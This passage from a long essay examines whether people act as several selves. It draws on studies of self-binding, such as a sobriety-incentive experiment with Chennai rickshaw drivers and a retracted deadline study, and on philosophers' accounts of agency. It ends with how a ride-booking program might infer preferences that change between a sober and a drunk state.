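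Schelling claims only that people act as if they had two selves, though he wonders whether there is any reason to rule out that they literally do. Some of his own examples, such as precautions against sleepwalking and against pulling off bandages while asleep, suggest that binding oneself is weak evidence for two literal selves. A patient who wears mittens to bed treats her sleeping body much as the woman treats her drunk self, even though a sleeping hand has no beliefs or plans.

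Monterosso and Ainslie (2009) report in *The Picoeconomic Approach to Addictions* that pigeons, too, have bound themselves by choosing to restrict their later options, at least when the means of doing so was very conspicuous. This doesn't require cleverness, because when both rewards are far enough off, the pigeon values a larger, later one more than a smaller, earlier one and picks whatever leads to it.

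### How today's choice becomes evidence

George Ainslie, the psychiatrist who thinks a person's interests bargain with each other, is more interested in people who leave a temptation within reach and still resist it. Many smokers say they just stopped one day. To explain how, Monterosso and Ainslie imagine a smoker who is trying to quit and badly wants a cigarette someone has offered her. An angel tells her how much she will smoke from tomorrow on, whatever she does now. If the answer is a pack a day, there is no point in refusing this cigarette, and if she will never smoke again, this one will do no harm, so she smokes it either way. She has a reason to refuse only if her future smoking is in doubt and she thinks today's choice has some bearing on it.

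Some made-up numbers show how this could work. Suppose the woman stays at a hotel with a bar and faces the same choice on three nights. Each night, drinking on is worth 50 to her at the time, and going to bed early gives her a clear head worth 90 a day later. Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, uses the same discounting formula as before, which divides a reward's value by 1 + kD. With k at 1 per day, these are the values on the first night:

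| | Tonight's choice | Tomorrow's | The third night's | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking on | 50 | 25 | 16.7 | 91.7 |
| A clear head the day after | 45 | 30 | 22.5 | 97.5 |

She drinks if she considers only tonight, but goes to bed early if a single choice settles all three nights. This is because the clear head always comes a day later than the drinks, and under hyperbolic discounting that extra day matters less when both rewards are further off. Under exponential discounting, if each day of delay halved a reward's value, the drinks would be worth more than the clear head on every night, in a ratio of 10 to 9, so adding the nights together would not change her choice.

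She does not have to choose the same way every night. She would most like to drink tonight and go to bed early on the other two nights, which is worth 50 + 30 + 22.5 = 102.5. But she will face the same temptation tomorrow, and if she gives in tonight, she has less reason to believe that she will resist it then. Suppose she will either resist on both of the later nights or give in on both. Resisting on both is worth 10.8 more to her than giving in on both, and resisting tonight is worth 5 less to her than drinking. Resisting tonight is therefore worthwhile only if it raises her chance of resisting later by about 46 percentage points or more.

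Monterosso and Ainslie use the term "personal rule" for a policy that someone keeps for this reason. They compare the person's successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating in any round but both do better if they keep cooperating. Two people can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. Tomorrow's self can't punish today's, but if today's self gives in, she loses confidence that later selves will hold out, and with it the future rewards she was counting on.

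Experiments support the arithmetic. In one that Monterosso and Ainslie describe, Kirby and Guastello had students choose between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one, either once a week for five weeks or once for all five weeks. Students were more willing to wait when one choice covered all five weeks. All eight rats in a similar experiment with sugar water showed the same pattern. Rats presumably don't bargain with their future selves, so this is evidence for the shape of the discount curve more than for any bargain. Students also became somewhat more patient when the experimenters merely suggested that their present choice might predict their later ones, which is more relevant to bargaining.

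Weekly temptations are harder to handle this way. With k at 0.25 per hour, as in the first example of the woman's evening, the drinks at midnight are worth 50 to her and the clear head 33. Next Friday's drinks are worth only about 1.2 to her now and the clear head about 2.2, so including next Friday narrows the gap of 17 by about 1. Adding every Friday for the rest of her life wouldn't close it. People who keep rules about weekly temptations must either discount long delays less steeply than this or gain something else from keeping them, such as pride.

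A personal rule also may not need more than one agent. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) also explains how a lapse can become a precedent that weakens later restraint. In its theory, people remember their past motives and feelings imperfectly, so they judge their willpower by what they have done. A single agent with a poor memory could do that. Either account would fit a placebo-drink experiment cited by Monterosso and Ainslie, in which people's craving surged because they believed they had taken a drink, not because of the alcohol itself.

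### Drivers who paid to stay sober

In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) tested whether heavy drinkers would give up money for an incentive to stay sober. For three weeks, 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, visited an office every evening except Sundays, where they took a breath test and could put money into savings. He paid a control group 90 rupees per visit whether or not they had been drinking. A second group got 60 rupees if they had been drinking and 120 if they were completely sober. A third group tried the sobriety incentive for three days and then chose, for about a week at a time, between keeping it and taking a fixed payment.

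When the fixed payment was 120 rupees, about half of the men chose the sobriety scheme, even though nobody could earn more under it. At 150 rupees, about a third still did, giving up 30 rupees on each day they arrived sober and 90 on each day they didn't, out of earnings of about 300 rupees a day. Becker and Murphy's rational addict would never do this. A few men may have been trying to please the researchers, but all the men chose three times over two weeks, and demand didn't fall as they learned what the scheme cost them.

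The scheme mostly led the men to put off drinking until after their evening visit to the office, rather than to drink much less. The control group came to the office sober 39% of the time, and the groups with access to the scheme did so about 13 percentage points more often. But those groups still reported more than five drinks a day, only 0.3 fewer than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

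The control group saved about 20 rupees a day at the office. The other two groups saved about 12 rupees a day more, after Schilbach adjusted for differences in what he had paid the groups. Their earnings didn't detectably change, and they spent only slightly less on alcohol, so being sober probably affected what they did with the money they had.

The men may have wanted to be sober while they were working and carrying their wages, and drunk later. If so, they got roughly what they paid for. If their sober selves were trying to stop their drunk selves from drinking, they largely failed.

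Such a strong demand for restraint is unusual. In an experiment on tedious work that Schilbach cites, 59% of students accepted limits on their later choices when the limits were free, but only 9% would pay 25 cents for them. He suggests that the drivers understood their problem better than most people do because they had been drinking for more than a decade on average.

A firm restraint may even prevent the hot state it guards against. According to Ainslie, people with opioid or alcohol addictions whose programmes allow them to use only on certain days report no craving on the other days, and observant Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week reportedly don't crave cigarettes on the Sabbath. So if the woman were certain she couldn't get her keys back, she might not want them at midnight.

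### The deadline study

For more than twenty years, researchers cited a 2002 study by Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch as evidence that people restrain themselves with deadlines and benefit from it. Sixty students had three weeks to proofread three documents. Some had a deadline every week, some set their own deadlines, and some had only a single deadline at the end. Students with weekly deadlines reportedly made 136 corrections on average, compared with 71 for those with only the final deadline. Self-imposed deadlines seemed to help too, but less.

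Hyndman and Bisin (2025), in *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”*, repeated this study with 124 people. Deadlines of either kind had no detectable effect on how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. *Psychological Science*, which had published the original, published the replication in July 2026.

The original data then turned out to be unreliable. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, found that 18 of the 20 students with only a final deadline had a "twin" who had made the same number of corrections on all three documents. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. The journal retracted the paper on 2 September. According to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* (2026), Ariely agrees that nobody can trust the data but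 says he isn't sure how this happened. He also co-wrote the Berkeley study of sexual arousal. The retraction doesn't show that anything was wrong with that study, but it is a reason to rely more on other researchers' retests, which found smaller effects.

The failed replication undermines the claim that deadlines help, but not the claim that people want them. When Hyndman and Bisin let people set themselves early deadlines, about nine in ten did so, although they would lose $2 for each day they were late. Wertenbroch, who asked the journal to retract the original paper and says he never had the data, draws the same distinction. Still, the result doesn't fit well with the idea that a shrewd earlier self outwits a lazy later one. Most of these people set deadlines that did them no measurable good, and fewer than half of all the participants finished the three tasks.

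### Signing away a later refusal

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and of mania or its milder form, hypomania, during which they may refuse treatment they would want when well. In a self-binding directive, a person who is well asks to be treated in a later episode even if he refuses treatment then. Schelling mentions a version that Rebecca Dresser analysed in 1982, in which a patient authorises a psychiatrist to have him committed to hospital if he refuses the treatment the psychiatrist prescribes during an episode.

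American law at the time did little to help people bind themselves. As Schelling puts it, Dr Jekyll could ask a hospital to lock him up, but the hospital had to release Mr Hyde when he asked to leave, unless he was dangerous enough to hold anyway. The law enforces promises to other people, but someone who makes a promise only to himself can release himself from it whenever he likes.

Dutch law has allowed self-binding directives since 2008. A patient who is well agrees in writing with a psychiatrist on which signs of relapse should lead to treatment and what the treatment may involve. If those signs appear and the patient refuses treatment, a court can order it.

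Schelling saw both appeal and danger in letting people bind themselves by law. Circumstances may change in ways the person didn't foresee. Spouses, employers or judges may pressure people into signing commitments that are supposed to be voluntary. The wrong self may also be the one who makes the commitment, as if Mr Hyde legally obliged Dr Jekyll to keep a supply of the potion in the house.

A directive makes the conflict between a person's states unusually explicit, because he has given opposite instructions about the same treatment. Which instruction should prevail is a separate question from how many agents gave them. A manic patient may refuse treatment because he is convinced he isn't ill, and a false belief doesn't make him a second agent. The psychiatrist and the court also enforce the directive, so the two selves needn't deal with each other.

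### Three moods and a bargain

In *Intrapersonal negotiation*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, a man with bipolar II disorder describes something closer to a negotiation. He models himself as three agents called Neutral, Hypomanic and Depressed. All three share his knowledge but interpret it very differently, and each thinks the others are more biased. Hypomanic finds Neutral boring and always wants one more day in charge. Neutral is wary of Hypomanic but finds his energy useful.

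Neutral arranged a bargain that was supposed to protect Depressed from suicide. In return, Hypomanic got more freedom, including to take physical risks. Several readers worried about these terms and urged the writer to discuss the post with a therapist or psychiatrist. He agreed to raise it with his psychiatrist. He thinks that preventing depression and treating it early has made much more difference than the bargain. He also says that Hypomanic now gives up control sooner mostly because other people help monitor him.

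This is probably about as close as a person comes to being several agents making a deal. Each party has its own aims and gives something up. But information passes freely between them, so if one broke the agreement and pretended it was an accident, the others would know at once, which is rarely true of separate people. They also share some important preferences, since he never stops caring about the people he loves.

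Neutral also wrote the post, and the writer says he couldn't have written it while depressed. He says Neutral thinks about the other two much more than they think about him, and he doubts that Depressed sincerely accepted the bargain. So the account of the deal comes from the party that proposed it, and it is hard to tell whether the others negotiated or whether one man, while well, imagined what would satisfy him in other moods. When a reader asked whether he was really three agents, he replied, "I am not actually three agents, any more than you are actually one." He uses the three-agent model because it describes his behaviour more simply than a model with two agents or nine would.

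### Does the drunk self plan ahead?

According to Schelling, the philosopher Jon Elster has suggested that this imbalance is typical, and that one self usually plans ahead and restricts the other's options while the other thinks only about the current episode. For the rarer cases where both plan, Schelling imagines each self hiring a lawyer, so that the lawyers can meet and bargain for two selves who never can.

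The Chennai experiment gives some support to Elster's view. The men chose their payment scheme for the following week during their evening visits, when some were sober and some were drunk. At the end of the study, a man with a blood alcohol level of 0.09%, the control group's average, was about 10 percentage points less likely than a sober man to choose the sobriety scheme over 150 rupees. The drunker men showed less interest in making a plan to stay sober, but they weren't sabotaging anyone's plan. Schilbach points out that alcohol may not have caused the difference, because the men who arrived sober may have been those for whom the scheme worked best.

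Hiding a bottle or cancelling a block on a gambling site can be a planned move against one's own attempt to abstain, or it can be giving in to an urge, depending on the timing. Someone who cancels a block and gambles a minute later has only given in to an urge. If the cancellation takes a day to come into effect, they have to cancel today in order to gamble tomorrow, which is planning. The same distinction applies to disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink, because its effects last for days after the last tablet. A patient who skips Tuesday's tablet so that he can drink on Friday is planning ahead. There is little good evidence on how often people do this, and someone who does it may be sober and calm at the time, in which case the planning doesn't come from a hot self.

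A person can evade her own rule, for example by spending money without noticing despite a strict budget, without any self having planned it. Monterosso and Ainslie argue that after a lapse, both her short-range and long-range interests may favour not noticing it. If she notices, she may try to stop, which would spoil the pleasure. She would also lose some of the confidence that helps her keep the rule.

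A drunk self may also have little need to plan. The sober woman has to arrange at six for someone to take her keys, because she won't be in charge at midnight. The drunk woman is in charge when the choice comes, so she can just drive unless someone already has the keys. Two equally clever agents in these positions would behave very differently, so a drunk or emotional self's failure to plan is weaker evidence against a second agent than it seems. A better test is whether she tries to change next Friday's arrangement once the keys are regularly out of reach. If she never does, even when somebody offers her the chance at midnight, the sober woman is probably dealing with a predictable change in herself and not with a rival.

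A real bargain would be harder to explain as the work of one agent. Suppose the woman loves karaoke when drunk and finds it mortifying when sober. At six, still sober, she books it for next Friday on condition that she takes the taxi tonight, and at midnight, drunk, she takes the taxi. One agent could do this because she wants her future drunk self to have fun. To find out, the friend could promise to drive her home every Friday whatever happens. If the woman keeps the booking, she made it out of kindness to herself. If she cancels because she no longer needs her drunk self's cooperation, the booking was her side of a bargain.

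## What do philosophers say makes a person one agent?

If the woman at the bar cancelled the karaoke as soon as she no longer needed her drunk self's cooperation, it would look as though two agents had been bargaining. Whether there really were two depends on what makes a person one agent, and philosophers disagree about that. Some think ordinary inner conflict already divides a person, while others think a person must be one agent to act at all.

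### Opposite pulls

In book IV of the *Republic*, Plato argues that inner conflict shows that the soul has parts:

1. Nothing can do opposite things at the same time, in the same respect and towards the same object.
2. Wanting a drink and refusing it are opposites.
3. Some thirsty people want a drink and refuse it at the same time.
4. So the part of them that wants the drink isn't the part that refuses it.

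Plato uses similar conflicts to show that anger is a separate part. Leontius passes some corpses, longs to look at them and is disgusted with himself. In the end he runs up to them, cursing his own eyes. Plato concludes that anger is distinct from appetite. He also argues that anger is distinct from reason, because Odysseus, furious with his disloyal maids, tells his own heart to be patient.

But someone can want a drink for its taste and refuse it because of the hangover. Taste and hangover are different respects, so one agent could be weighing both. Davidson (2004) points out in *Problems of Rationality* that people often have good reasons both for and against doing something, and that this is too familiar to need a special explanation.

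The argument also requires both pulls to be present at once. At six o'clock the woman wants to take the taxi, and at midnight she wants to take the car, but premise 1 allows one thing to do opposite things at different times. If she is torn at midnight, the argument applies, but it shows only the same parts in her as in a sober man who refuses a drink. Alcohol might change which part determines what she does, but the argument gives no reason to think it adds a part. A part also needn't be an agent, since thirst alone has no beliefs.

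### Causes that aren't reasons

Davidson's argument for dividing the mind, first published in 1982, starts from how we explain actions. When someone acts intentionally, a desire and a belief cause what she does and also make it reasonable from her point of view. For example, a woman might take her coat because she wants her keys and thinks they are in it. The difficulty is explaining how anyone can act against her own judgement of what is best.

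He adapts an example from Freud. A man in a park trips over a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he worries that the branch may be sticking out, so he gets off, goes back and returns it to the path. Suppose he had decided that, all things considered, going back wasn't worth the trouble. He would still have had a reason to go, but by his own reckoning he had a better reason not to.

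Davidson rejects two easy explanations of apparent cases of acting against one's better judgement. The first, which he calls the Plato Principle, is that nobody knowingly does this. The second, the Medea Principle, is that an alien force overwhelms the person's will, as when Medea, enraged and set on revenge, begs her own hand not to kill her children. Davidson objects that if this is what happened, she didn't act intentionally, and we could blame her only for not resisting harder.

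Davidson's solution is that one mental event can cause another without being a reason for it. This often happens between people. If the bar's owner wants the woman to stay and plays her favourite song, his wish causes her to stay, but it isn't her reason for staying. He thinks something similar can happen within one mind, if the mind contains partly independent groups of beliefs, desires and memories. Someone can then hold two contradictory beliefs, one in each group, without ever accepting the contradiction itself.

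Suppose the woman thinks at midnight that the taxi is the better choice, but drives anyway. She has already considered her wish to drive and judged that other reasons outweigh it. The wish still leads her to drive, without giving her any reason to think her judgement was wrong. Davidson would explain this by a division in her mind. But if she sincerely thinks at midnight that driving is best, her choice fits her judgement, and there is no conflict between them for him to explain.

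Even a divided mind needn't contain two agents. Davidson holds that a belief has its content only because of its place in a large and mostly rational network of other beliefs. A separate drunk agent would need such a network, but almost all of the woman's beliefs are the same drunk as sober, since she still knows what a taxi is and where she lives. Anger doesn't produce a second agent either. Medea doesn't act at all if her fury just moves her hand as a gust of wind might. If she kills for revenge, she acts for a reason, and she is still the same woman who loves her children.

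### A matter of degree

Plato and Davidson divide a person at a single moment, but Derek Parfit was more interested in what connects her over time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. He argued that a person is likewise nothing more than a brain, a body and a series of related physical and mental events. He appealed partly to split-brain patients, who in some experiments seem to have two streams of consciousness. This is hard to explain if each of us is a single inner subject.

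If there is no such subject, psychological connections link the woman at six to the woman at midnight, such as memories, lasting beliefs and intentions she carries out. There can be more or fewer of these, so this kind of unity comes in degrees. Parfit suggested that the connections over a day are strong enough if there are at least half as many as there are over a day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

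Ordinary drunkenness doesn't bring the woman anywhere near that threshold. Even a blackout removes only a few hours of her memories, and a rage usually removes less. A drug that took away most of what she knew and cared about might bring her below it. If the drug then wore off, the woman at breakfast would be strongly connected to the woman at six but only weakly to whoever was there at midnight, which would be a better case for a second agent than ordinary drunkenness is.

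### Rationality at a moment

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that we can judge whether someone is rational without assuming any unity over time. On his view, what a person ought to believe at a given moment depends on her state of mind at that moment, and her own past and future opinions matter only in the way that other people's do.

Hedden compares Frank, a physicist who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything new, with a conference of physicists who each hold one of those views. Frank looks irrational, while the conference does not. Hedden thinks the physicists may disagree only because they have different evidence. Frank's evidence stays the same all day, and if the physicists all had the same evidence, they too should all believe the same thing.

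Hedden's main argument uses a thought experiment in which a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and builds exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is her. But if we know what evidence each copy has, we can work out what each ought to believe without settling that question. Hedden concludes that the rules of rational belief shouldn't mention personal identity.

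He rejects the rule that you should already believe whatever you expect to believe later. For example, someone who expects to overestimate her driving ability after drinking tonight shouldn't conclude now that she will be able to drive safely. She should treat her later opinion like a weather forecaster's, trusting it only as far as it rests on good evidence and good judgment.

Critics reply that people whose beliefs don't fit together over time can lose money for certain. Suppose the woman thinks at six that there is a 50% chance her friends will order a fifth round, and that if they do, she is 75% likely to end up over the driving limit. After the fifth round she has learned nothing else relevant, but she now puts the figure at 65%. Using the numbers from Hedden's own example, the bar's owner could offer her these bets, to be settled by a breathalyser:

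| Her winnings, in dollars | No fifth round | Fifth round, over the limit | Fifth round, under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets she takes at six | −5 | 30 | −70 |
| Bet she takes after the fifth round | No bet | −35 | 65 |
| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Each offer looks fair to her at the time, so an extra cent is enough to make her accept it. But whatever happens, she loses $5, minus the extra cent or two.

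Hedden answers that two people with different beliefs could lose money between them in the same way, as in a prisoner's dilemma, without either being irrational. Insisting that one person's bets must fit together over time assumes what he denies. Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, objects that rational rules can govern processes that take time, such as reasoning, as well as momentary states. Hedden, in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, replies that such rules may exist but would derive from more basic rules about single moments.

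On this view, when we judge whether the woman is rational, her sober selves at six and at seven are already related much as two people are, so drink doesn't divide her in any special way. That doesn't make the two selves two agents, since Hedden argues that we needn't settle who is identical to whom. His argument here concerns beliefs, and showing the same for what she wants would take more work.

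### One body and one life

Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, supposes for the sake of argument that Parfit is right and no deep fact makes her the same person over time. She argues that she must regard herself as one agent anyway:

1. A person has to act, and has only one body to act with.
2. If her impulses gave that body contradictory orders, she would achieve nothing, so she has to settle the conflict.
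3. When she deliberates, she sees herself as choosing between her desires for reasons, and not as waiting to see which is strongest.
4. So she has to regard herself as one agent at that time.
5. Most of what matters to her takes time, so she also has to regard her later self as the same agent.

Korsgaard thinks a person is better compared to a state than to a nation, Parfit's comparison. Citizens form a state by adopting procedures for settling conflicts and making decisions. The state isn't something mysterious beyond its citizens, but people who share a territory badly need one. A person also needs a way to settle conflicts. One split-brain patient tried to hug his wife with one arm while the other pushed her away, and a person can't live like that for long.

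A person's sober and drunk selves never exist at the same time, so they don't compete for control of the same body. Korsgaard accepts that having one body over time isn't enough to make someone one agent, since the body could belong to a series of agents. Her case for treating a woman who is sober at six and drunk at midnight as one agent therefore depends on how the woman's purposes connect over time. A second agent would need purposes of her own that didn't depend on the rest of the woman's life. But at midnight the woman wants to drive to her own home, in a car she will need on Monday. Similarly, an enraged man who plans to humiliate his brother at Christmas expects to be there to see it.

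Korsgaard adds that a person can change drastically and keep her identity if she brings the change about herself, but not if wholly external forces impose it on her. Someone who takes a drug because she sincerely wants to be braver can still be the author of her new courage.

By this standard, a spiked drink threatens a person's unity more than a drink she bought. But buying the drinks doesn't make the woman the author of everything that follows, since she chose to relax with friends, not to stop caring whether she crashed. Anger is harder to classify because somebody else may provoke it while the angry person keeps it going. Korsgaard leaves open a similar case, in which someone changes drastically after a tragedy or trauma.

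### Whose desire is it?

Harry Frankfurt asks which of her desires a person sides with. Rovane (2017) explains in *Is group agency a social phenomenon?* that, on Frankfurt's account, people have desires about their desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want that desire not to move her to act. Frankfurt calls wanting a particular desire to lead to action a second-order volition, and says a person acts with free will when she acts in line with one. He calls a creature a wanton if it follows its strongest desire without caring which desire that is.

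Frankfurt's account allows at least three descriptions of the woman at midnight. She may want to drive home but wish that this desire didn't move her, like an addict who hates his addiction. The desire then isn't fully hers, but it doesn't belong to a second agent either, because it is only an urge. Or she may be glad to be someone who drives home after seven drinks. If she sides with that desire whenever she is drunk and against it whenever she is sober, she has two opposed sets of second-order volitions, which is the best case for two agents that Frankfurt's account offers. Or she may not care which desire wins. For Frankfurt, a creature with no second-order volitions isn't a person, so very heavy drinking seems more likely to leave no person in charge of her body than to add a second one.

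Rovane doubts that second-order volitions always represent what a person really thinks. She has sometimes wanted to be someone who is keen to go to political rallies, but she dislikes crowds, and there are other worthwhile ways to be politically active. When she considers everything, she concludes that she needn't go and that her wish to want to go is a mistake. Similarly, if the woman spends Friday afternoon wishing that she didn't enjoy drinking with her friends, her drunk self may have better judgement about that, though not about the car.

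### Two meanings of unity

Korsgaard goes further in her 2009 book *Self-Constitution* than in her reply to Parfit. She argues that someone who identifies only with her passing desires, and not with a principle for choosing among them, is "a mere heap" of impulses and not an agent. This might describe a drunk person who follows one urge after another.

In *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*, Garnett (2011) asks why an agent can't identify with a desire about her desires. Korsgaard's worry seems to be that the agent could always step back from that desire and see it as just another force inside her. But the agent could step back from a principle too, and would then need another principle to judge it by. Korsgaard had replied elsewhere that this regress stops at principles that are part of what it is to take control of one's actions. Garnett answers that this is exactly what Korsgaard's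 argument was supposed to prove.

He supports his objection with one of Frankfurt's examples. A mother decides she has the strongest reasons to give up her child for adoption. When it is time to sign the papers, she can't bring herself to do it, though she hasn't changed her mind about the reasons. She is acting on a desire she wants to follow rather than on a principle, yet her choice seems to express who she is. Similarly, someone who gets drunk and phones a sister she had resolved never to speak to again may be acting very much as herself.

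Garnett also thinks Korsgaard uses "unity" in two senses. In one, a person is unified if she has some settled way of deciding, much as Canada's constitution lets its foreign minister speak for the whole country. In the other, she is more unified the better her way of deciding holds her together. Korsgaard's example of poor unity is Jeremy, a student who sits down to study, goes for a walk to clear his head, enters a shop to look at a book, meets a friend and goes to a bar. The noise gives him a headache, so he goes home without having a beer and is in too much pain to study.

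Garnett says Jeremy may be following one principle all evening, which is to do whatever he most wants at the time. A thoroughly virtuous person could have the same evening if her projects clashed and her luck was bad. So wandering from bar to bar while drunk doesn't show that a person is no longer one agent.

The two philosophers also discuss a case from Parfit that closely resembles handing over the keys. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals signs a contract to give the peasants the land he will inherit. He expects to become more conservative, so he gives only his wife the power to cancel the contract and makes her promise not to, even if he asks. Korsgaard says he is at war with himself because he treats his future reasons only as obstacles.

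Garnett replies that even a supremely virtuous person might have to do something similar if she had good evidence that her character would get worse. Korsgaard could say that such a person expects to become irrational, whereas the nobleman expects only to have different values. But Garnett thinks the nobleman could easily see his later self as irrational too. He might believe that every nobleman, himself included, has a reason to look after his peasants, and that in old age he will fail to act on it.

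So hiding the keys doesn't show that the woman is two agents, but her reason for hiding them is a little more informative. If she expects that at midnight she will misjudge how well she can drive, she is protecting herself from an error. If she expects to judge it accurately but care less about the danger, her position is closer to the nobleman's. Her advantage over him is that she will probably agree with her earlier self again by breakfast.

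### Plans that continue through the night

Michael Bratman explains an agent's unity through planning. On his account, as Rovane describes it, an agent can plan a project with many steps and keep track of how her present actions fit into it. Her thoughts at different times refer to each other. For example, when she books a taxi at six, she expects to remember at midnight why she booked it, and at midnight she remembers expecting this. She can also adjust the plan when she learns something new.

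The woman can cancel the taxi without breaking these connections, since an agent can change her plans. They would break if, at midnight, the booking seemed to her like something a stranger had done. A good candidate for a second planner would also need its own plans, which continued from one drunken night to the next without her sober self taking part. Ordinary drinkers usually remember at midnight what they arranged at six, and there is little sign that they keep separate plans. An angry person may plan revenge for months, but he usually works on the plan when he is calm too, so it belongs to him rather than to a second agent.

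*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) also argues against Hedden that rationality includes at least one requirement that applies over time, the requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. If the woman decides at six to get home safely but leaves the details for later, she is required to settle them at some point. This requirement doesn't forbid changing her mind, so it is much weaker than a requirement to take the taxi.

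### Agents made by commitment

Rovane agrees with Korsgaard that people make themselves into agents, but she doesn't think that each body must contain exactly one. She starts from the idea that every agent is committed to being rational in certain ways, such as avoiding contradictions, accepting what follows from its beliefs and ranking its options consistently. She adds the converse, that wherever there is such a commitment, there is an agent. People take on the commitment because a project requires it, and a project may need a whole human life, only part of one, or several people.

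Rovane's example is a philosophy department designing a PhD course. If its members merely voted, they could justify a requirement to students only by saying that it had won the vote. So they pool their thoughts and work out what would be best given all of them. Rovane thinks a single agent can then reason through several people. Each professor's other projects may belong to a separate agent that is slightly less than a whole human being.

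This is also her answer to Korsgaard's argument from the body. Split-brain patients regain their coordination without deciding to, and other animals coordinate their limbs without being committed to rational unity. So a shared body ensures coordinated movement without ensuring that all the thoughts inside it belong to one point of view.

On this account, drunkenness would create a second agent only if it came with a project of its own. In Charlie Chaplin's film *City Lights* (1931), a millionaire treats the Tramp as his best friend whenever he is drunk and doesn't recognise him when sober. Suppose the drunk millionaire also kept his promises to the Tramp, noticed when he had let the Tramp down and criticised himself for it, without weighing this against his sober concerns. He would have much of what Rovane requires. In *Why do individuals matter?* (2006), Rovane gives Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde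 as the most famous fictional case of several persons in one human being, and says that certain dissociative disorders may produce something similar in real life.

Rovane's account gives little reason to find two agents in the woman's ordinary Fridays, because drinking more and driving home aren't projects that require her to organise a separate set of beliefs and values. If she feels at midnight that she ought to have kept to her plan, she is still holding herself to what she decided at six. Anger comes a little closer to producing a second agent, because an angry person often has a view about what others deserve and reasons from it. But if he expects to defend his actions to his family the next day, he hasn't separated that view from the rest of what he thinks. The account therefore has the odd result that a sober professor may be a better candidate for housing two agents than a drunk woman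 at a bar.

### Agents inside agents

On Rovane's view, we usually have to choose between counting the whole as an agent and counting its parts as agents, because thoughts that belong to one point of view are typically missing from the other. Roelofs's view allows both. In his example of Alfie and Bettie, the couple with linked brains, messages between the two brains may be slower and less reliable than messages within each. If Alfie also prefers quick answers and Bettie prefers certainty, they will sometimes reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Roelofs thinks we could explain this by treating each of them, and also the couple, as an agent.

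Rovane might object that we need the concept of an agent to know whom we can argue with or make promises to, and nobody could talk to Alfie without Bettie hearing. Roelofs answers that we also use the concept to explain behaviour, and dividing an agent into smaller ones can help with that. The smaller agents needn't be fully independent, since ordinary people rely on other people's reasoning all the time. They needn't all be capable of reflection either. Some psychologists believe that people have one fast, inflexible system for responding to the world and another that is slower and more flexible. If they are right, both systems might be agents, though only the second would be a rational one.

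Drunkenness would create a new part of this kind only if it produced a cluster of beliefs and desires more closely linked to one another than to the rest of the woman's mind. State-dependent memory may slightly loosen some links, but reminders usually restore them. If the fast system is an agent, it already existed at six, and alcohol has only given it more influence. The same is probably true of a burst of anger. Of these philosophers, Roelofs requires the least for one person to contain several agents, but even on his view ordinary drunkenness probably doesn't add one.

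### Facts, words and what reason requires

Roelofs and Rovane could disagree about how many agents there are in a real person who lived like Chaplin's millionaire. Roelofs could count the man's drunk and sober parts as agents and the whole man as a third. Rovane could count only the two parts, if nothing in him was committed to bringing his two lives together. They could still agree about everything he remembered and did, and about what he would do the next time he drank. They would disagree mainly about how to use the word "agent". Rovane's use would help the Tramp decide whether he could hold the sober man to a drunken promise, and Roelofs's might help a psychologist explain the man's behaviour.

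Parfit and Korsgaard also agree on many of the facts, since neither thinks a separate inner self holds a person together. Korsgaard distinguishes between explaining a person's behaviour from the outside and deciding what to do as that person. An observer could describe the woman's evening as a series of loosely connected events. But when she decides how to get home, she has to treat the decision as her own.

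Korsgaard and Rovane also differ on whether the millionaire would find that he had to reconcile his two lives if a friend told him about them, which is easier to investigate. Korsgaard's argument suggests that he would, because he has one body and one life to organise. Rovane's suggests that he might not, as long as each set of projects could go on without the other. Ordinary drinkers often do try to reconcile their states, by apologising the next day or resolving to drink less, which fits Korsgaard's view. But Rovane's argument is about people with separate projects in each state, so a fair test would need to study them.

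Hedden and those who believe in requirements over time disagree about whether a person's earlier plans bind her later. Suppose the woman remembers her plan at midnight, has learned nothing new and drops it because she now cares less about a crash. If Hedden's view extends to preferences, her only reasons to take the taxi come from what she believes and wants at midnight, and her six o'clock decision adds none. Someone who thinks that plans bind us over time may say that she has failed to do something she owed herself. The two sides could agree about how alcohol had affected her and how many agents she was, and still disagree about whether she had failed in this way.

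## How should an observer infer and weigh preferences that change with state?

Anyone who wants to help the woman at the bar needs to know what she wants, whether or not the plan she made at six binds her. A friend, a doctor or a program that books her rides home has to infer her preferences from what she does. If her sober and drunk preferences conflict, the helper also has to decide which to serve.

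### One function for two states

Suppose a ride-booking program has records of 100 Friday nights, but not of what the woman drank. Its designers assumed that she has one fixed utility function and sometimes chooses at random. In a common version of that assumption, the difference in utility between two options is the natural logarithm of the odds that she picks the first.

| Nights | Times she took the taxi | Inferred utility of the taxi minus that of the car |
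|---|---|---|
| 60 sober | 57 | 2.9 |
| 40 drunk | 4 | −2.2 |
| All 100 together | 61 | 0.4 |

The program has only the last row to work from. That row suggests that the woman hardly cares how she gets home, although she cares a lot in both states. The program would predict a taxi with 61% confidence every Friday, and it would recommend the car as soon as parking got slightly cheaper.

A model with a hidden state gives her two utility functions and estimates which one applied each night. Suppose a long bar bill suggests a 50% chance that she is drunk. She takes the car on 90% of drunk nights and 5% of sober ones. If she takes the car, the chance that she is drunk rises to

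(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%

That night then counts almost entirely towards the estimate of her drunk preferences. The program re-estimates both functions and recalculates the chances for every night, repeating these two steps until the numbers barely change.

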